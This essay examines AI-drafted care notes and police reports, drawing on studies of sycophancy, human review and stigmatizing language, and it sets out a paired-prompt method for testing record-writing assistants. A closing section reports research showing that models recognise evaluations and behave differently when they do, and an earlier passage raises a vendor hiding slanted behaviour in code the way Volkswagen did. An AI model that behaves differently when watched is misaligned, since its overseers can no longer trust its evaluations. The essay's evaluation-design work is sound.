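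Stanley's evidence of a motive is an old training slideshow from Vigilant Solutions, a licence plate reader company that Motorola bought in 2019. In it, the company recommended that officers leave the readers out of their reports when they could. Its stated reason was that the police may withhold methods if describing them would help offenders avoid detection. Stanley thinks the company wanted to play down its product during a controversy over sharing drivers' data with immigration authorities.

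The slideshow is an example of a company advising people, not of an AI tool altering a report. Stanley gives no example of a tool doing that, and doubts that any company does it yet. He compares the risk to Volkswagen's cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cheated on them. That case proves a manufacturer can hide such behaviour in code, but it isn't evidence about police software.

The argument still deserves attention because this kind of slant would be hard to catch. If software drafts a report from body-camera audio and nobody mentions the plate reader aloud, even an accurate draft would omit it, and comparing the draft with the recording wouldn't reveal the omission. A required field for the officer to list the equipment used would probably help more than an instruction to be neutral.

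The vendor's interests can also conflict with the requester's. An officer whose Taser failed has good reason to write that it failed, while a vendor that also makes the Taser might prefer vaguer wording. Making the model agree with officers less often wouldn't solve this problem, and could make it worse if the software also accepted fewer of their corrections.

### Keeping the absent person's account

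Telling models not to be sycophantic worked badly in *ELEPHANT*. When the researchers told models to be less validating or less indirect "when it is appropriate to do so", the models tended to apply the instruction to nearly every user or to almost none. Rewriting users' messages in the third person reduced some kinds of sycophancy, but Llama 70B still found neither side of a quarrel at fault in 68% of pairs.

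Asking GPT-4o for two opposite perspectives made it less likely to accept the user's framing. But the same instruction would be dangerous in a record, because a model given only the worker's account would have to invent Mr Hale's.

Attribution has better support. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), researchers had a model write neutral summaries of conflicting claims from Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles about the Night Attack at Târgoviște, a 15th-century battle. With a standard prompt, the model often chose one side's version and scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. When instructed to preserve the conflict, it scored 1, largely because it attributed disputed claims with phrases such as "Romanian sources state". The test covered only one battle, and the model had both sides' claims, while an assistant relying on the worker's account has only one side's.

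Hedging one account is a poor substitute for including another. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 replies about ambiguous social situations. In 63 of them, the models used words such as "maybe" but still built the reply around one interpretation. "Mr Hale may be falling because he drinks" has the same fault, since it contains a hedge but no other explanation.

Quoting the subject helps most when the requester took part in the dispute. Suppose Mr Hale won't let the worker look at his stairs, and she types, "He was aggressive with me." The assistant could ask what he said and did, and then write, "Mr Hale raised his voice and said, 'You're not my daughter.' The worker felt threatened and left." A reader may still conclude that he was aggressive, but could also conclude that he resents being checked on.

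A quotation can mislead too. The worker may remember only the worst thing he said, and on the page it will look like proof. If the tool has a recording, it should check the quotation against the transcript and include what came just before it.

The assistant should take equal care when recording that a question wasn't asked. If the worker never brought up alcohol, "Mr Hale did not mention drinking" is true but makes him sound secretive. "The worker did not ask Mr Hale about drinking" is fairer, but the assistant can write that only if it knows she didn't ask. She may have asked and left his answer out of her message, so when the assistant doesn't know, it should check with her.

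Sometimes the assistant also has to tell the worker that the evidence doesn't support her wording, and efforts to make the assistant pleasant can make this harder. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which training five models to sound warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. Isley and colleagues found a smaller effect from a prompt alone. When they told Claude Sonnet 5 to engage more receptively with the user's perspective, its deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56.

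The increase almost disappeared, with a score of 0.48, when the model first wrote its answer and then reworded it without changing the judgement. A recording tool could likewise first decide what the evidence supports and then write to the worker, "I can see why the neighbour's remark worried you. It doesn't show a lasting problem, so I've recorded it as the neighbour's remark. Did you notice anything yourself?"

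The assistant can also overcorrect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* counts "false balance toward absent parties" as a form of sycophancy, where a model hedges a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation. If the worker watched Mr Hale drink half a bottle of whisky, writing "Mr Hale was allegedly drinking" casts doubt on her account for no reason.

An assistant that stores memories of past conversations should also store its own objections. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared ways of storing such memories and found less sycophancy with summaries that kept the assistant's position than with any of the off-the-shelf systems it tested. If in March the assistant questioned the worker's theory about drink but stored only the theory, it might treat the theory as settled in April.

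### The worker was there and the model wasn't

The worker could object that she met Mr Hale and the model didn't. She heard his tone, saw the state of his kitchen and will be held responsible for the note. Professionals often notice things before they can explain them, so a model that discounts her view because she hasn't typed out her reasons may be ignoring the best evidence anyone has.

She is right about what she saw, and the assistant should accept it without asking for proof. But it can't rely on her in the same way for what happened before she arrived, because she wasn't there when he fell and doesn't know what the neighbour saw unless she asked. She was there for the argument about the stairs, but she was one of the two people arguing, so her account gives only one side.

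The assistant doesn't have to overrule her either. If she still thinks Mr Hale has an alcohol problem, it can record that as her view, with her reasons, but not as an established fact.

The model will sometimes be wrong, because it works from a few typed remarks or an incomplete transcript. It should therefore ask what the user's wording is based on instead of correcting it, and it should ask only when the answer could change what a reader believes.

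Asking even a well-judged question can make an assistant harder to sell. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic replies as better and were about 13% more willing to use the model again. Workers may also prefer a tool that writes what they already think. If a council chooses software by asking its staff, it won't hear from Mr Hale.

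## Does human review make it safe to treat AI text as a draft?

Mr Hale's worker can change any sentence of the note before she saves it under her name. One could therefore argue that much of the care recommended so far is unnecessary, because the assistant's text is only a draft and can be rough if a professional who was there corrects it and takes responsibility for it.

Police departments that use AI often argue that human review makes it safe to treat the AI's text as a draft. A spokesperson for the police in Boulder, Colorado, told Westword that every report is still "100 percent the responsibility" of the officer who writes it. Officers in Aurora, also in Colorado, typically paste the AI's text into a Word document, revise it, and then transfer it to the department's records system.

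Mr Hale's worker can also answer a manager's questions about the note afterwards. But review protects him only if she notices what is wrong with the draft and her changes improve it. Research on police reports has mostly examined whether reviewers notice errors, and a large study of medical notes shows how reviewers' changes affect the notes.

### How a recording becomes a police report

The best-known AI tool for police reports is Draft One, from Axon, which also makes body cameras. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, say that hundreds of US departments use it. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man’s Hand*, and a July 2025 investigation by EFF, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, describe how it worked at the time:

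1. The officer's body camera records an encounter, and software transcribes the audio.
2. The officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime, how serious it was and whether anyone was arrested.
3. Axon sends the transcript and these details to a language model, with its own instructions for writing a report. In 2024 the model was OpenAI's GPT-4.
4. The model writes a narrative. It usually covers the background, what the officer did, how the suspect reacted and the grounds for suspicion. Placeholders in square brackets show where the officer should add something.
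5. The officer fills in or deletes the placeholders and corrects the text.
6. The officer signs a statement that Draft One generated the report and that the edited text matches what they remember.
7. The officer copies the text into the department's records system. When the officer closes the window, the draft disappears.

Draft One doesn't use the video. According to EFF, Anchorage's deputy police chief pointed out that if officers "saw something but didn't say it", the camera wouldn't pick it up. The officer therefore has to add what nobody said aloud as well as correct errors.

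Axon built in features to make officers read the draft. Besides the placeholders, a department can have the software insert deliberate errors for officers to find, or require officers to write a minimum share of the text themselves. The minimum was as low as 10% in a pilot in Warren, Michigan, according to Fradella and White. EFF notes that officers can quickly delete the placeholders, and that Axon told one Colorado department about a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

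### The officer who turned into a frog

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing report-writing software when it produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog. A sergeant explained in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* that the body camera had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The story reached a national audience in January 2026 through Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog*. WDBO, a Florida radio station, says the software was Draft One, though the department was also testing a rival product, Code Four.

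The sergeant said the department learned "the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports" from the episode. It is a poor test of human review, however, because almost anyone would notice an error as obvious as the frog. In an account in the AI Incident Database, an officer named Sever describes what may be the same draft, though he remembers the film as a Harry Potter movie. He thought "this really looks like an officer wrote it" until he reached the frog.

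*How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that a different film could have caused a much more dangerous error. If a crime drama had been on, the draft might have included a threat or a gun, and neither would look out of place in a police report.

Draft One has also made more plausible errors. In October 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that the tool had written that someone with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats" against a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that". Fradella and White note that police caught this error while testing the tool on an old case. An officer relying on memory at the end of a shift might well have missed it.

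The FAS memo describes tests at Carnegie Mellon University in which the input for one assault report indicated, without giving a reason, that the victim had not gone to a medical facility. The AI wrote that the victim had refused to go. A health worker told California legislators that after a patient with HIV mentioned pine needles in the yard, an AI tool described the patient as an "intravenous drug user". *SB 524 (Arreguín)*, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), cites the case as a reason for rigorous review.

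Such errors are hard to catch because they resemble what a reader expects. People do refuse ambulances, and police reports do mention threats, so the reviewer has to remember the exact point or go back to the recording. Mr Hale's worker would face the same problem with "falls frequently", since many 81-year-old men do.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers tested human review by asking experienced police officers to correct prewritten reports containing invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. This was a university exercise, and nobody had trained the officers to edit AI text, so officers on duty might do better with practice or worse when calls are waiting.

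People who edit a draft also tend to keep its wording. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of people writing audio descriptions of videos, better drafts cut the time by more than half, but editors could still miss subtle inaccuracies or keep phrases from the draft. Audio description has little to do with police work, but the editing is similar.

An error in a police report can damage a case even if it has no bearing on it. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, described an "otherwise excellent" AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. If an officer swears in court that such a report is accurate, defence lawyers can prove the officer wrong and raise the mistake for years afterwards. The prosecutors' office decided not to accept any police narrative written with AI.

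Courts provide only a limited check on errors in police reports. Nearly all criminal convictions in the US come from guilty pleas, so the police report is often the main account used to decide a case. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, adds that reports influence whether a suspect stays in jail before trial. A report may keep someone in jail for weeks before a lawyer compares it with the footage, if one ever does.

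### Time saved and time spent checking

Careful checking takes time, so a very large time saving should raise some suspicion about how closely people are reading. Axon has advertised Draft One with a claim from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut report-writing time by 82%. Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the first independent trial, told Proof News he thought the number was "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates. KQED reports another figure from Fort Collins, an average of eight minutes per report with the software and 23 without.

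Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One or write as usual. Across 755 reports, the software made no significant difference to the time between opening a report and submitting it. Reports had previously taken about 55 minutes on average, and the researchers designed the trial to detect a saving of ten minutes. It could have missed a small saving, but an 82% cut would have been about 45 minutes, well above that target. A further analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no saving.

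Even so, about half of the Manchester officers who used the tool said it had saved them time, Adams explains in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). That makes other self-reported savings hard to trust, though they may be accurate. For example, officers who used a different system, described in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), reported saving about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual time.

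Experience elsewhere has been no better. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that Anchorage tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. In England, Hertfordshire police tested a different tool that turned video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to figures Adams gave the ACLU. The Open University, whose researchers evaluated the pilot, says the statements were harder to read than those officers wrote and sometimes contained invented content. This was the tool's first version, and the Manchester trial tested software from 2024, so newer products may be faster and more accurate.

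A better draft may not save time if the reviewer still has to check all of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians changed only about 8% of the text in 24 AI-drafted reports and rated the drafts about as good as their own work. They still reported no significant time saving, because they were responsible for the reports and had to verify everything.

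The more thoroughly people review a draft, the less time the software saves, and departments mostly buy it to save time. This makes it harder to justify rough drafts by relying on human review. Social care faces the same conflict, so a council whose pilot saves hours, like Swindon's, should find out how much of the remaining time is spent on checking.

### What reviewing does to memory

Reviewing a report may also leave the officer with a weaker memory of the event than writing one would. Adams, a former police officer, says in the RTI podcast that friends still call him about incidents that he attended but never wrote up and can't remember. He argues that writing is a form of thinking, and that officers will recall less as their job shifts from writing reports to reviewing them. The concern is reasonable, but the podcast cites no measurement of this effect in police work.

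If he is right, review gets weaker because the officer has less to compare the draft with and, later in court, may remember the report better than the event. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief on the same podcast, imagines an officer under cross-examination saying, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it."

Adams doesn't think police should give up these tools, but he suggests that officers begin with an outline, rough notes or a spoken account, let the model put it in order, and then edit every sentence. For Mr Hale's worker, this could mean typing three lines about the visit before she sees any AI text. If she writes "didn't smell drink, carpet loose in hall", the assistant has better evidence, and she has her own account to check the draft against.

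### Would a supervisor notice?

Many police reports go to a supervisor after the officer has signed them. In a later experiment, Adams and other researchers asked 92 supervisors to judge 80 reports from a randomized trial. The supervisors had an average of almost 22 years' experience approving reports. Officers had written 20 of the reports with Draft One, and the supervisors did no better than chance at guessing which ones.

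Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. By Adams's estimate, using the software moved a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Overall quality did not differ significantly. The accuracy result (p = 0.038) deserves some caution because the researchers tested six aspects of quality, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six, but this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the same supervisor rated every aspect of a given report. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seems, not how well it matches the footage.

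The police managers approved about 22% of the AI reports and about 22% of those written without AI. They were strict with both, but no stricter with the AI reports, even though they rated them as less accurate and less complete. The lower rating for completeness makes sense because the software works only from audio. The ACLU takes the result as a sign that experienced police managers aren't fooled by AI reports, but that seems too generous given the equal approval rates.

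A care manager who checks notes for style may also miss this kind of error. She can send back a note that sounds robotic, but she can't tell that "maybe" is missing because she never met Mr Hale.

### Who wrote which sentence?

If a false sentence reaches the final report, a court may want to know whether the officer or the software wrote it. When EFF published its investigation in 2025, that was nearly impossible to establish with Axon's Draft One, because it saved neither the first draft nor later versions. Its logs showed that an officer had requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed a setting, but not what the officer had edited. According to EFF, Axon has promoted these logs as its main transparency measure.

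Some departments couldn't identify which reports had involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a period of about four months, but only because it required each one to include a line mentioning Draft One, which staff could search for.

An Axon product manager said at a public event, "we don't store the original draft and that's by design." He said the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors. Another Axon representative compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report.

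The comparison would be fair if the officer had written the draft, since records offices let staff discard their own working papers. But as EFF replies, a Draft One report mixes the officer's writing with the software's, and the draft is the only evidence of what the software contributed. Without it, an officer who lied could blame the AI, and an honest officer who missed an AI error couldn't prove that the AI had made it.

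### When the law requires police to keep the draft

Since January 1, 2026, California's Senate Bill 524 has required state and local police agencies to keep the AI's first draft when they use AI to write reports from body or vehicle camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. According to *SB 524*, a law firm's summary, the report must name every AI program used and include the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

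The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that shows who used the AI and which recordings it worked from. Only the signed report can count as the officer's statement.

Utah's SB 180, passed in 2025, also requires a disclaimer, and officers must certify that they checked the report for accuracy. EFF considers California's law stronger because of its rule on first drafts. When California's governor signed it, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply. Police would have to persuade Axon to change the product, find their own way to save the drafts, or stop using it.

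Disclosure and a signature do little on their own to improve review. Draft One already included an acknowledgement for officers to sign, but a signature only shows that an officer accepted the report, not how closely they read it. Keeping the first draft is more useful because someone else can compare it with the final version and the footage. For example, a supervisor would have good reason to question an officer whose last 50 reports match the AI's drafts word for word.

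This rule also weakens the argument that the AI's text is only a draft. Suppose a Californian officer gets a draft with the false sentence about threats against a woman's life, and deletes that sentence. The signed report is correct, but the agency still has to keep the draft containing the accusation, perhaps for decades. A defence lawyer might use the draft to show that the software is unreliable. Someone skimming the file might think the accusation came from a witness. By the definition used for care notes, the draft has become a record of what the software wrote, though not of what happened.

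The agency can reduce this danger by storing the draft separately and marking it clearly as unverified. Destroying the draft would protect the person it describes from one false sentence, but it would also destroy evidence of how often the software makes such mistakes. If the model writes carefully from the start, the stored draft will contain fewer false statements.

The law requires only the first draft to be kept, so if an officer generates a second draft and edits that one, the version they worked from might be lost. The law also seems not to cover an officer who types a few facts into a general chatbot, as the immigration agent did with ChatGPT, and it doesn't apply to care notes.

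EFF expected many more states to pass laws in 2026, and police departments have kept adopting AI report-writing tools. Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, describes a small but growing number of users in Michigan, where the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution. On December 2, the Independent called AI police reports "a growing concern as use by departments expands" (posted on the Drudge Retort as *AI Police Reports Are a Growing Concern*).

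### What doctors add to AI notes

Researchers can compare many drafts with their final versions when a hospital keeps both. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* at the University of California, Irvine, where outpatient clinics tried two commercial AI scribes between late 2023 and mid-2025. They used software to search 66,297 pairs of note sections for 251 words and phrases that earlier researchers had identified as stigmatizing.

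At least one of the listed stigmatizing terms appeared in 21.4% of the AI's drafts and 24.0% of the sections that clinicians finalized. Clinicians added a term to 5,453 sections and removed one from 3,307, which was fewer than a quarter of the draft sections that contained any. The researchers conclude that editing can be a net source of stigmatizing language in patients' records.

That result depends on the word list, which makes it weaker evidence against the argument that reviewers make rough drafts safe. The software matched words and phrases regardless of whether the sentence was stigmatizing in context. The most common term was "control", which accounted for about a third of all matches in the drafts, but a doctor who writes that a patient's "blood pressure is under control" isn't insulting anyone. Similarly, "failure" may refer to a heart and "aggressive" to a tumour.

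Matches of all kinds rose by 16%, from 19,877 to 23,116. Without "control", which became less common, they rose by 29%, so the increase must come from other words. The counts of what clinicians added and removed suggest which ones.

| Term | Times added | Times removed | What it could mean in a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| "states" | 1,176 | 67 | Plain attribution, or a hint of doubt |
| "apparently" | 853 | 8 or fewer | The clinician didn't see it, or doesn't believe it |
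| "control" | 831 | 1,101 | Usually a medical term |
| "declined" | 593 | 229 | The patient said no, or the patient's health got worse |
| "believes" | 481 | 619 | The patient's opinion, or a hint that it is wrong |
| "unsure" | 252 | 474 | Often the patient's own uncertainty |
| "refused" | 109 | 12 | The patient said no, with a suggestion of blame |

"States" and "apparently" account for well over half of the net increase, and both are ambiguous. Researchers often count such words as signs of doubt, but a clinician who changes "The patient fell twice" to "The patient states that he fell twice" may only be restoring an attribution that the AI left out. If so, the study would have counted a good correction as new stigma. "Apparently" is harder to defend because it names no source.

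Clinicians removed "unsure" nearly twice as often as they added it, which suggests the opposite problem. Some may have settled the question by checking the patient's file, but others may have deleted the patient's own "maybe" to make the note tidier. Someone would have to read the sentences to find out.

Clinicians also added "unreliable" 13 times, "adamant" 12 times and "poor historian", a medical phrase for a patient who gives a confusing account, 11 times. These are small numbers across 66,297 sections, but each addition could affect how the next doctor treats the patient. Clinicians removed some unkind words too, including "demanding" 25 times and "drunk" 13 times.

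The researchers also left out 32,034 pairs in which the final section was empty, so they couldn't count stigmatizing terms that were removed when a clinician deleted a whole section. They also had no notes written by the same clinicians without AI to use as a comparison. Those notes might have contained even more of these terms, so the result isn't evidence that AI drafts make notes harsher. It is good evidence that reviewers bring their own habits to the text, so nobody should assume a final note is kinder or more neutral than the draft.

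### How much the draft still matters

A simple formula shows why human review doesn't make the quality of the draft irrelevant. Let D be the number of errors in a batch of AI drafts, c the share that reviewers catch, and A the number of errors they add. The number in the final records is:

D × (1 − c) + A

Suppose the drafts contain ten errors, and reviewers catch 70% of them but add one of their own. Four errors reach the file. Halving the errors in the drafts lowers that to 2.5, and so does training reviewers to catch 85%. How the model writes would make no difference only if reviewers caught every error.

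Better drafts can also make reviewers less careful. Quinn warns that users check a new tool closely and then get comfortable with it. If reviewers caught six of the ten errors in the old drafts but only one of the five in the better drafts, four errors would reach the file either way. Removing only the obvious mistakes could have this effect, because workers who never see one have less reason to look for a subtle mistake, such as a missing "maybe".

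The assistant should therefore take most care to avoid the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Mr Hale's worker will probably correct a wrong name or a hospital stay that never happened. She is less likely to notice that "maybe twice" has become "frequently", or that the note doesn't mention how he fell. If the assistant keeps his words, names the neighbour as the source and lists the questions nobody asked, she doesn't have to reconstruct these details from memory.

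The assistant can also help with what she adds. If she changes "Mr Hale said he fell" to "Mr Hale apparently fell", it could ask whether she has a reason to doubt him, and record the reason if she does.

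## How can an assistant's handling of records be tested?

An operator that adds a destination signal to its system prompt can't tell from reading a few notes whether the signal has improved them, because a model's output varies from run to run and a careful tone is easy to mistake for accuracy. A paired-prompt test can measure how the signal changes the text. The operator needs a second experiment to find out whether the new text leads to better decisions about people like Mr Hale.

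### Setting up the pairs

The test starts with a fixed set of source material, such as transcripts or workers' accounts of 200 home visits. People who know the work write an answer key for each visit before any model processes the material. The key lists the facts a later reader needs, who said each thing, and what nobody established.

The model then writes a note of each visit under several prompts that differ in one sentence.

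| Version | Sentence in the prompt |
|---|---|
| No destination | None |
| Private draft | "The worker will use this text as her own notes." |
| Record | "This text will go into the adult's care file." |
| Record the subject will read | "This text will go into the adult's care file, and the adult will read it." |
| Wording control | "Only the worker will see this text, as a reminder." |

The version that doesn't say where the notes will go shows what the model does by default. Without it, a difference between the other versions could mean either that telling the model the notes would become a record made them better or that telling it they were a draft made them worse. The November 2026 stakes experiment did not include such a version.

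The wording control is a second prompt that describes the private draft in different words. If the notes from the two private-draft prompts differ as much as notes from the draft and record prompts, the model is probably reacting to phrasing and not to the destination. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that even neutral paraphrases of a set of questions significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 open models. Writing several sentences for each destination would be safer, because the result wouldn't depend on a single wording.

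Mentioning a care file also makes a request sound more serious. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. A further control could stress how serious the visit was without saying where the note will go. The operator can also run every version with and without its rules on attribution and gaps, to see whether mentioning the destination has any effect beyond that of the rules.

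Each prompt needs repeated runs because one note may be a fluke. The team could count a version as having an error if at least two of its three notes have one. Running five prompts three times on each of 200 visits produces 3,000 notes.

Whoever scores the notes should see the source material and the answer key but not the prompt. *Context Over Content* shows that information other than the text being judged can change a model's scores. In one comparison, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 judged 33.1% of borderline responses unsafe, but only 23.3% of the same responses when told that high scores would lead to the release of the model that wrote them. It was given statements like this in 4,560 judgments and never mentioned the consequences in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning wouldn't have exposed the problem.

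Scorers can also recognize the version from its layout, so the team should remove headings such as "Care file" before scoring. *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* describes a sensible routine for human scorers, in which three specialists listened to the recording of each consultation, then scored a human summary and an AI summary without knowing which was which.

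### What to count

The scorer splits each note into statements that make one claim each. Five measures then cover the main errors:

- **Unsupported claims per 100 statements** = 100 × statements the source doesn't support ÷ all statements
- **Omissions** = material facts missing from the note ÷ material facts in the answer key
- **Sources kept** = reported claims that name the right source ÷ all reported claims in the note
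- **Unsupported labels** = labels in the note with no observation behind them
- **Matched hedges** = hedges on statements with weak evidence ÷ all hedges

Here are the scores for two notes about Mr Hale. The answer key has three material facts: he reported falling last week, he thought he might have fallen twice, and a neighbour said he had been drinking.

| Measure | "Mr Hale has an alcohol problem and falls frequently." | "Mr Hale said he fell 'last week, maybe twice'. A neighbour said Mr Hale had been drinking." |
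|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims per 100 statements | 100 (2 of 2) | 0 (0 of 2) |
| Omissions | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sources kept | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Unsupported labels | 1 | 0 |
| Matched hedges | No hedges | 1 of 1 |

A lenient scorer might count the first note as mentioning a fall and so record two omissions instead of three. The team should settle such questions before scoring starts.

Any measure can mislead when used alone. A blank note would score perfectly for unsupported claims while recording nothing. Adding eight true statements about Mr Hale's kitchen to the first note would cut its rate of unsupported claims from 100 to 20, although both false claims would remain. The team should therefore also report the number of unsupported claims per note.

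If the test only counts hedges, a model can raise its score with needless ones, such as "possibly" before Mr Hale's date of birth. The matched hedges measure prevents this, but a note with four doubtful statements and one well-placed hedge still scores 100%. The team also needs to measure the share of doubtful statements that are marked as doubtful, which is 25% for this note. Naming the source should count as marking the doubt, because otherwise a model could raise its score by adding "possibly" to a remark already attributed to the neighbour.

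Some errors also matter more than others. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025), four doctors rated errors from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal) in notes that seven AI scribes made of eight acted consultations. The average rating was 4 or higher for 18.8% of the inventions but only 5.3% of the omissions. Omissions were so common, though, that they made up 60% of these serious errors, so testing only for inventions would have missed most of the serious errors.

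Draper and colleagues added up the ratings in two ways. One used the rating w, and the other used eʷ − e, which gives a fatal error 146 points and a negligible one 4.67. A fatal error therefore counts as much as 2.5 negligible ones on the first scale and about 31 on the second. Nobody can prove which scale is right, and a product could rank well on one and badly on the other, so reporting both is reasonable. The ratings concern only a patient's health, so for care files the scale would need to cover other harms, such as an unfair reputation or lost care hours.

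### Two tests of fairness

Like Rickman's swapped-gender study, the first test keeps the facts of each visit and changes only the person's gender, ethnicity or age. The team should repeat the swap in every version of the prompt, because a destination signal can help every group and still leave one worse off relative to another. Suppose the signal cuts the omission rate from 20% to 10% for men and from 30% to 20% for women. Both groups benefit, but the rate for women is now twice the rate for men, up from one and a half times.

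The second test changes who is asking. Suppose a recording captures the argument between Mr Hale and the worker about his stairs. The model gets the same transcript twice, once with a request from the worker and once with a request from Mr Hale. The scorer counts how many of each person's disputed claims the note states as plain fact:

requester's advantage = share stated as fact when that person asks − share stated as fact when the other person asks

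If the assistant states 50% of the worker's disputed claims as fact when she asks and 30% when Mr Hale asks, her advantage is 20 percentage points. A fair assistant would give each of them an advantage of about zero.

Earlier two-sided tests gave the model each person's own account, so they couldn't separate favouritism from missing information. A shared transcript separates the two. But many assistants will only get the worker's account, so the team should also test that case and check whether the note makes clear that Mr Hale's side is missing.

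### A worked result

Suppose the team compares the private-draft and record versions of 200 visits and gets these invented results.

| | Record version has an unsupported claim | Record version has none |
|---|---|---|
| Draft version has an unsupported claim | 20 | 30 |
| Draft version has none | 14 | 136 |

Unsupported claims appear in 50 of the draft versions (25%) and 34 of the record versions (17%). In 156 pairs the two versions agree, so those pairs can't show which is better. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses the other 44. If the destination made no difference, they should split roughly evenly. They split 30 to 14, which gives:

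(30 − 14)² / (30 + 14) = 256 / 44 ≈ 5.8

If the destination had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about 16 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.016).

This is fairly good evidence that the two prompts produce different error rates, but the size of the difference is much less certain. The error rate was 8 percentage points lower with the record prompt, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 14.4, so the prompt might make hardly any difference or might prevent more than half of the errors.

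The result also doesn't show whether the destination caused the drop. The team needs the wording control to determine that. The record versions may have fewer false claims only because they leave more out, so the team has to check for omissions too. Someone should also read the 14 notes in which only the record version had errors. Those errors may be due to chance, or the model may have filled in what care files usually contain.

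The p-value is valid only if the 200 pairs come from separate visits and the team chose this comparison in advance. Five notes from each of 40 visits would also make 200 pairs, but a confusing visit would then count five times. If the team made 15 independent comparisons, it would have about a 54% chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.05 even if no prompt had any effect.

### When the model recognizes the test

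A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to distinguish test runs from real ChatGPT conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable from their format, for example when the question looked like an exam.

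A model's output doesn't always show that it has recognized a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating a model's activations into text. The translations showed signs that Claude had recognized a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real use. The translations can be wrong, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

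Recognition matters only if it changes what the model writes, and Nayan and colleagues found that it can, at least in small and medium-sized open models. Telling 35 of these models that a situation was real, or that a grader would assess the reply, reduced their compliance with harmful requests by about 5 percentage points on average. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points. A destination sentence that mentions a "real care file" could therefore change a note because of the word "real".

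A paired test offers some protection against a model that recognizes the test in every version, because the model may change all its notes in the same way. But if the model writes unusually carefully throughout, its private drafts will look as good as its records, and the team could wrongly conclude that the signal is useless.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test from the task itself and recognising it from the test's surroundings. If a worker's real request would look just as suspicious, the test is still a fair guide to how the model treats it. Recognition from the surroundings is the bigger problem, because an invented worker who supplies two neat remarks about an invented Mr Hale may not look much like anyone who uses the tool.

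Williams and colleagues avoided much of this by replaying real conversations. They removed names and other identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled these replays as tests about as often as it did real conversations. The method also predicted how often most kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, though for one kind the prediction was 21 times too low.

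The team left out traffic from OpenAI's API and its enterprise product, so the results are little evidence of how a care tool built on the API would behave. To test that, the tool's operator would have to replay its own requests, each time adding a different sentence about where the text will go. Those requests describe real people who never agreed to take part, and someone who knows about Mr Hale's fall might recognise him even with his name removed. A council would need to approve the test and keep the material on its own systems.

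### Can a model score the notes?

Scoring 3,000 notes by hand would take physicians about 500 hours. They took about ten minutes per summary in the study that produced PDSQI-9, a scoring form for AI summaries of medical notes. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini fill in the same form, which took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary. At that rate, 3,000 notes would take about 18 hours and cost about $150.

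In Croxford and colleagues' study, the model's scores agreed well with the physicians' (0.818, where 1 is perfect). This result probably makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because some of the summaries came from weak models that the researchers had instructed to make mistakes, and raters agree more easily when quality varies that much. In another medical study, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model agreed with physicians on 93.1% of classifications when both used the same explicit criteria.

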